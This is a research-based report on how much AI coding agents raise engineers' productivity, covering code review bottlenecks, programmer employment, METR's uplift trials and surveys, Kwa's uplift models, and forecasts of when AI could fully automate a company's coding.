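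After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted closed tasks and completed projects in the firms' planning software. Neither rose by a statistically significant amount, and the results rule out a rise of more than 12%. The average predicted time to complete a task didn't change, which suggests that larger tasks weren't hiding a gain. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code written and work finished to slower code review.

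A firm counts as an adopter in this study even if most of its engineers rarely use the agents. The results may therefore understate what agents do for people who use them heavily.

One company with much heavier use did double its pull requests per developer. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the firm did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

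The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though people have a reason to split their work into smaller pieces under such a target. Features and bug fixes also increased more than routine maintenance. Developers worked on slightly more days each month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and found a 1.46-fold rise. The rest came from a company-wide increase in early 2026, which better models may or may not have caused. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. Output rose 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance.

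Reviewers couldn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change didn't rise. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but developers usually revert only changes with obvious faults and may keep code that is slow or hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, but He and colleagues couldn't tell how many repaired bugs in new AI-written code.

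The studies look inconsistent mainly because they count different people and different kinds of output.

| Study | Whose output it counts | Rise in pull requests | Rise in finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Developers who took up interactive agents | 65% | 20% more releases |
| Chen and Stratton | All engineers at firms that adopted agents | 23% | At most 12% more closed tasks |
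| He and colleagues | Developers at one firm with unlimited AI spending | 46% to 109% | Not measured |

The result from He and colleagues is compatible with the others, because a merged pull request isn't a finished product. Among the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, the percentage increase in releases was about a third of the increase in pull requests. If the same ratio held at the company He and colleagues studied, doubling pull requests would increase releases by about a third.

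None of the three studies measured developers' work after April 2026, so they don't cover the newest models. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the gains today may well be larger than those the studies measured.

### Handing the review to agents

Companies could remove the review bottleneck by letting agents do the reviewing. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that they should, because people tend to approve agents' code if it looks right and passes the tests, so mandatory human review causes delay and provides little protection. Agents would approve routine changes, while people would check those that are risky, involve a new design or need someone to be legally accountable. Monperrus offers no new data, and the argument depends on how well agents review code.

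The best evidence comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They collected 1,800 past pull requests that each contained a bug people later confirmed, and didn't tell the review agents that there was a bug to find. On the 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier.

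Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging the code, and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The second result is more impressive because the original reviewers had missed all of those bugs. It doesn't prove that agents review better than people, because Yang and colleagues chose 500 bugs of each kind, and in real projects reviewers may catch far more bugs than they miss, or far fewer. The test also didn't penalise agents for false alarms, which waste engineers' time.

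Agents performed up to 25.5% worse on private code. More of the bugs there depended on how the rest of the project worked, and the models couldn't have seen the code during training. This matters because most companies would want agents to review private code.

An agent reviewing code may also miss mistakes made by another copy of the same model. Monperrus suggests having several different models review each change and requiring them to agree. In Yang and colleagues' tests, using multiple agents improved bug detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Instructing a single agent to explore the code more widely improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more.

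AI review hasn't clearly relieved human reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Those who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the number of pull requests, though overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to try it. Of those asked, 71% said their own reviewing had shifted towards questions such as whether the design was sound and the change did what it was meant to. Half said review had become less useful for learning new ways to write code, which counts against Monperrus's claim that agents can spread knowledge through a team as well as people do.

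Some people who submit large amounts of agent-written code already get little human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For the developers who submitted the most work through agents, the rate fell below 30%. This group's rate was already about 50% in early 2024, so agents aren't the only reason it is low.

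Even if coding and review were instant, the 100-hour example would still include 60 hours of deciding what to build, designing it, testing it and releasing it. For 1,000 programmers to produce ten times as many releases, agents would have to cut the 100 hours to 10.

### Programmers' jobs

Employment figures provide a separate check, but higher productivity can raise or lower the number of programmers employed. If each programmer produces 30% more and customers want 30% more software at the lower price, companies need the same number of programmers. If customers want only 10% more, companies need about 15% fewer.

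Steady employment is therefore compatible with a large uplift. It would be harder to explain if agents could do the whole job, because companies could then meet extra demand with agents instead of people.

The number of programmers in the United States has kept growing, but more slowly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, used a monthly government survey to follow jobs in which programming is an important skill, and found that annual growth has been about 3 percentage points lower since the release. Over three years, that would leave about 9% fewer programmers than the earlier trend would have produced.

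Crane and Soto checked whether the slowdown in programmer employment happened because programmers worked in struggling industries. They estimated how many programmers there would have been if they had stayed the same share of each industry's workforce, and found that industry trends couldn't account for the slowdown. But the slowdown began more than two years before coding agents became common, so agents can't be the original cause.

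Chen and Stratton found no clear change in employment at firms that adopted agents. Their results rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but are consistent with a fall of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers.

More recent figures are mixed. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, notes that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average salary had risen slightly. But Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, reported in November that demand for engineers had stalled, based on US hiring records and job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies.

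Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software job listings had risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment among young developers had fallen 20%. One would expect this if agents took over simple coding tasks and companies needed experienced people to direct and check them, though companies may also have cut junior hiring for other reasons. The listings are evidence against full replacement, since employers that could get all their programming from agents would have little reason to advertise for senior programmers. However, they don't show how much more each programmer now produces.

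## Measuring how much faster engineers work with AI

An engineer with an uplift of 2 does twice as much with AI as without it. To measure uplift, researchers have to find out how much the same engineers would get done without AI, which gets harder as fewer engineers work without it. Researchers have run experiments, asked engineers for estimates, and tried to infer uplift from the amount of code engineers write.

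### Speed on old tasks, speed on new tasks and value

AI changes which tasks people choose as well as how fast they do them, so the measured uplift depends on which tasks researchers compare. METR (2026) separates three measures. Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the work people did before they had AI. Uplift on new tasks is the time saved on the work they do now. Uplift in value is the increase in what their work is worth, taking into account any change in what they work on.

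Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then doubles the engineer's speed on pull requests but doesn't help with documents. The old workload now takes six hours, an uplift of 1.33. If the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of task, the new workload is four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. METR assumes for illustration that the value of the work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, which puts the uplift in value at 1.41.

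The differences between the three measures grow as AI gets faster. The first two rows of this table are METR's examples, and the third uses the same formulas with a larger speed-up.

| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.0 |
| 20 times | 1.90 | 4.47 | 10.5 |

In the last row, the engineer does ten days' work in a day, but that work is worth only about four and a half times as much as a day's work before. The value measure falls between the other two only if people know how much AI helps them and choose their tasks to produce the most value. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind this result.

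METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible example. In April 2026, its model Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Even if the job took the engineer the whole month, the uplift on this task would be 48-fold. But nobody had thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time, so they probably added much less value than four years of the company's usual work.

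A whole staff's output can rise less than any of these measures because of bottlenecks such as the one Chen and Stratton found in code review. The number of releases has generally risen much less than the amount of code.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Before 2025, most experiments found that AI made programmers faster, but many used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server. Others counted lines of code or commits, which can rise without more work getting done.

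METR designed its trial to avoid both problems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. METR then chose at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. Since the developers had fixed the tasks in advance, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting up work or padding the code.

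The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, an uplift of about 0.84. Beforehand, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

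Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, which suggests that it was less useful to people who already understood the code.

These models are now very old, and 16 developers on mature projects aren't typical of all programmers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the data, assuming that results vary between settings as much as they do in medical and economic trials. It concludes that repeated trials could plausibly find developers taking anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI.

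The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured matters more today than the slowdown itself. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Skilled engineers can therefore sensibly estimate how long their work takes and still be wrong about whether AI is helping.

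### Why the second trial broke down

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
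| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, though neither rules out a slowdown. METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

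A single missing task of that kind can hide most of the uplift. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten tasks take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial finds no uplift.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish them if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. People who ran agents while doing other work found it hard to record how long a task had taken.

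METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had the same task of speeding up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

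That figure compares one model with another, so calculating the uplift over working without AI requires knowing the older model's uplift. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast at this job, for example, Fable 5 would have made them about 3.6 times as fast. The job also has an exact measure of success, the script's running time, and agents do unusually well on work with such a measure.

### Asking engineers

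Surveys are cheaper than trials, and they can cover people who would refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

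Changes in what people work on could explain much of the difference. Someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI could truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast, even if the website hardly matters.

METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, which is almost a direct question about programmer-equivalents. METR expected higher answers to this than to a question about how many months the respondent alone would need, because extra people have to coordinate, but the answers weren't clearly higher. Respondents may have given their general impression of AI's usefulness without working out the number of people, so these answers are weak evidence about headcount.

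Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. They gave all three figures in the same survey, so the first relies on memory.

METR has several reasons to suspect the answers are too high. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions, and METR could inspect public work by two of them. It was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to.

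Anthropic surveys its staff about how much AI increases their productivity, and their estimates have risen. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR describes its own figure of about 2x for March 2026 as consistent with the Opus 4.6 survey. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The increase could come from a better model, but different people answered and the questions may have differed.

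The March question asked about projects that staff would have worked on regardless, which should exclude Cadillac tasks. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about their current work anyway.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. In its review of the report, METR objected to the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. It recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and question managers as well as the people doing the work.

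### From eight times the code to an uplift above 2

Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024. The company warns that this figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that the figure still implies an uplift above 2 for Anthropic's researchers. Kwa's simplest model treats research output, *Y*, as a combination of code, *C*, and everything else researchers do, *N*:

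*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1 − β)

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor of *M* and the other work stays the same, the uplift is:

*U* = *M*^β

With half of researchers' time spent on coding and eight times as much code, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This is more optimistic than Amdahl's law, under which the same researchers could never become more than twice as productive by coding faster. Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code, while Kwa assumes that researchers can use extra code, for example to test more variations of an idea.

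To check how much this assumption matters, Kwa used a more general model with a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. If coding becomes *g* times as fast, then:

*U* = (β*g*^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1)

Setting *M* to 8 and β to a half gives these results:

| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
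|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 (easy to substitute) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel out. If extra code is hard to use, researchers move their time to other work, so coding must have become extremely fast for code output to rise eightfold. If it is easy to use, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The stability is partly a coincidence, because the effects cancel almost exactly when *M* is close to e², or 7.39.

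If σ is zero, every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, as under Amdahl's law. Even instant coding would then only double the time available for the other work, so researchers could use at most twice as much code. Either this case doesn't describe Anthropic's researchers, or they are writing a lot of code they don't need.

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, so Kwa also modelled the two separately. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between them, the eightfold rise would be consistent with a speed-up of 22.6 times on low-stakes code and 2.8 times on high-stakes code. The uplift would then be 2.49, and it ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the splits Kwa considers plausible.

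### Could the uplift still be below 2?

Kwa's estimate depends on how much of the new code is useful and on how researchers spend their time.

AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, the code for tasks done with AI was somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long as the code for tasks done without it. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code. With that figure, the version with high- and low-stakes code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

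Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of about two in the growth of code per person. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and reached 8 times by mid-2026. Newer models don't seem much wordier than those of late 2025, so most of the later rise should be real. That argument alone doesn't establish an uplift of 2, because if all of the earlier rise came from wordiness, engineers would be producing only 3.2 times as much real code, and the Cobb-Douglas formula would give an uplift of 1.8.

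Researchers may also write more code that does something new but hardly helps their research. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. A rational researcher would spend an hour on such code only if the result was worth at least as much as an hour of ordinary coding by hand. Most people at METR write such code less than 25 times as fast as they would by hand, so it should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code that would take as long to write by hand. That minimum is so low that such code could still make the estimate too high. If half of Anthropic's new code were worth almost nothing, the uplift would fall to about 2.

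People may also write code because working with agents is fun or because company policy encourages it, which would undermine the assumption that researchers divide their time sensibly. If they enjoyed coding so much that they raised its share of their time from half to three quarters, their other work would halve, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be the square root of 8 × 0.5, or 2. Such a mistake is plausible, because developers in the first METR trial misjudged even whether AI was saving them time. Kwa thinks that inexperience with AI partly explains their error and that this doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff.

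The assumption about coding time may be a bigger weakness. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding because that was roughly the median of what people found reasonable, but admits substantial uncertainty. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift above 2 only if that share was more than a third, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Surveys of developers elsewhere put the share between 11% and more than 60%, depending largely on whether debugging counts as coding. The table uses the same formula to combine this uncertainty with doubts about the code.

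| Increase in useful code | Coding was 25% of the work | Coding was 50% | Coding was 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times (all of it) | 1.68 | 2.83 | 3.48 |
| 4.4 times (allowing for wordiness) | 1.45 | 2.10 | 2.43 |
| 2.5 times (also allowing for low value) | 1.26 | 1.58 | 1.73 |

The bottom row uses a figure from Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, who suggested that code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Rush thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but that Kwa infers too much from a single measure.

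The eightfold figure is also an average, and individual researchers may differ widely from it. If half the researchers wrote twice as much code and the other half 14 times as much, their average uplift would be 2.58 instead of 2.83.

On the other hand, Kwa's model assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which seems reasonable if coding took up half of researchers' time, but a figure between 1.5 and 2 would also fit the evidence. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after AI, and by having people grade samples of old and new code for usefulness.

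Kwa estimates serial uplift, which is how many times faster every researcher would have to be at everything to match the benefit of AI. Parallel uplift is how many times as many researchers the company would need to get the same result. Under the AI Futures Project's square-root rule, a serial uplift of 2.5 is worth 6.25 times as many people. The rule could also reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's much bolder statement that a small company can increasingly match one ten times its size, because ten times as many people is worth a serial uplift of only about 3.2.

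Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress depends on researcher speed to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 would make progress 1.77 times as fast if computing power stayed the same. This may be why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress.

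### Why a large uplift doesn't mean that agents can replace people

Kwa's estimate and all the trials and surveys concern people working with AI, not agents working alone. In a hypothetical example, two companies each have 1,000 engineers, and the unit of output is what one engineer produces without AI.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers without AI | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Engineers with agents | 10,000 | 3,000 |
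| Agents alone | 100 | 2,800 |
| Uplift | 10 | 3 |
| Output lost if the engineers leave | 99% | 7% |

At the first company, nearly every job needs a little human judgement, such as working out what the customer wants. With agents doing the rest, engineers can finish ten jobs in the time they used to spend on one, but without the engineers the agents finish almost nothing. AI speeds up engineers less at the second company, but its agents could already replace them.

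Agents can outperform people on research work when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run as fast as possible. Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. On a research problem in AI safety, two people closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A team of agents closed 97% of it with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed the experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

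Choosing what to do next is harder to delegate to AI. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An agent working alone would face both situations, so it would avoid some of the researchers' mistakes but also miss many of their good decisions.

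Tests of the newest models also suggest that people still add a lot. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

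To measure how close agents are to replacing people, researchers need to compare agents alone with people using the same agents. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing both on the same tasks and repeating the comparison as new models appear. If adding a person makes less and less difference, replacement is getting closer, however much AI speeds people up. METR could add agents working alone to its fixed-task experiment without recruiting people willing to give up AI, the problem that spoiled its second trial.

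## Forecasting when AI will replace a company's programmers

Forecasters usually choose a measure that has been rising, guess what level it will reach by the time agents no longer need people, and extend the trend to that level. The AI Futures Project has changed its main measure twice since April 2025, from time horizons to uplift and then to the pace of AI research at one company. Its predicted dates have moved later and then earlier, sometimes because of new evidence and sometimes because the forecasters changed their method.

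### Extending the time horizon

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, from April 2025, forecasts when there will be a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do the coding of a company's engineers far faster and in far greater numbers. The simpler of its two methods starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated that 80% time horizons were doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was a month and a half, while Lifland's was ten years.

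They also each gave a 40 to 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. For people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day projects, and they thought this might be true of AI too. The table counts from March 2025 and assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

| Horizon needed | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 4.5 months | Date if each takes 10% less than the last |
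|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

If growth accelerates, requiring a time horizon 80 times as long delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. Each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months for making the agents cheap and fast enough, and subtracted time to account for AI speeding up AI research along the way. Each got a median forecast of 2027 with this method.

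### Adding up the gaps

The other method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks with automatic scores. The forecasters extended past scores along an S-shaped curve, which projected that agents would match the best people on these tasks in 2026. They then listed the gaps between such an agent and a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates.

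| Gap | What agents must become able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebase size | Large changes to programs of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Interacting projects | Work on several programs that connect | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
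| Specialisation | A leading AI company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The totals understate how long the forecasters expected the whole path to take, because most of the estimates have a long tail on the slow side. For example, Lifland's 80% range for longer tasks runs from 2 to 144 months.

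FutureSearch was the most optimistic of the three about longer tasks, but it allowed 62 months for everything else, compared with 24.5 for Lifland and 16.6 for Jurkovic. The forecasters disagreed mostly about how long it would take to get from an agent that can do long, tidy tasks to one that can do the job.

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch said the biggest disagreement was over missing feedback. Developers train agents with ratings or automatic tests, which are hard to supply for work that takes months to check. Schwarz argued that if a project takes people six months, producing or verifying the training data for it may take about as long. Schwarz also doubted that progress on small programs would carry over to very large ones, and expected trouble with communication, such as deciding which agent does what and how to combine the results. Lifland and Jurkovic had relied on an estimate that token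 prices were falling about 50-fold a year, while FutureSearch expected about 10-fold.

Later evidence supports some of this. Epoch AI's estimate that costs fall 13-fold a year is much closer to FutureSearch's figure, and agents still finish few of the assignments in SWE-CoWork, where nobody gives them the requirements. But the newest agents' rapid gains on staff-level work suggest that they are now improving quickly at work without clear instructions.

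| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Gaps method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The last row allows for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics. None of the overall medians is 2027, the year the superhuman coder arrives in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to after 2050. In May 2025, after criticism, Lifland moved the medians from the two methods to 2029 and 2030.

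### Different curves through the same data

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal and worked through the forecast's code. The main objection concerned the accelerating curve, because the forecasters' choice of curve determined much of the answer. "Superexponential" describes any curve that rises faster than an exponential, and there are infinitely many. Titotal showed two that fitted METR's data closely with the same number of adjustable parameters. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a horizon of only a few months.

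According to titotal, the forecasters also had little evidence that the model worked, their write-up misdescribed parts of the code, and every simulation started from exactly 15 minutes even though METR's estimate had wide error bars. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but disagreed about the method.

The forecasters later reported a bug in their code that overstated how much AI would speed up its own development on the way to the superhuman coder. In their example, the code had AI research going 3.06 times as fast at the halfway point, when it should have been 1.87 times. The bug made the median forecast about nine months too early.

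Another year and a half of data hasn't settled which curve is right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Doubling every 4.5 months would have raised the longest horizon to 21 hours by November 2026, and the accelerating curve would have raised it to 47 hours. The latest reported figure is about 40 hours, or one working week, which is closer to the accelerating curve. But METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are uncertain enough to be consistent with both predictions.

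AI Futures Project argues that the horizon's growth will accelerate because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. This is a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that acceleration had begun by 2025.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that gave a median of 2032 for the superhuman coder, up from 2027 or 2028 in the old model. The forecasters attribute most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding, rather than to new evidence. Lifland's own forecast moved by only about two years, because Lifland had distrusted the old model and already settled on 2030.

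Lifland put the automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone, at mid-2032, with a 10% chance of it arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of it arriving after 2085. The AI Futures Project says it based only some of the model's parameters on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". When one reader changed the guess about acceleration so that the time horizon grew exponentially with the computing power and research put into AI, the forecast for the automated coder moved to 2042.

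In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, so the forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

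### Extrapolating uplift

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to see "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group instead gave the most weight to the uplift AI gives software engineers at the leading AI companies.

An uplift of 1 means that AI has no effect, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is *U* now and has to reach *R*, and uplift minus 1 doubles every *D* months, the wait in months is:

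*D* × log₂((*R* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in May 2028. Uplift should reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November, so anyone who can measure uplift can check the forecast well before 2028.

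Each of these inputs is uncertain. Kokotajlo treated the 1.04 to 1.2 from METR's second trial as close to a lower limit on present uplift, while responses to an Anthropic staff survey in April averaged 4. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. Adjusting for Mythos Preview being ahead of the usual trend lengthens this to 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose 5 partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

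METR's survey of technical workers suggests even slower growth. The workers' estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work imply that uplift minus 1 doubled about every 7 months in the year to March 2026. Their forecast for the following year implies a doubling time of 20 months.

The table shows when uplift would reach 20, counting from mid-August 2026.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
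|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | April 2030 | October 2031 |
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

The required uplift affects the forecast less. The group's full model gives an uplift of 32 in its median case, and using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's forecast.

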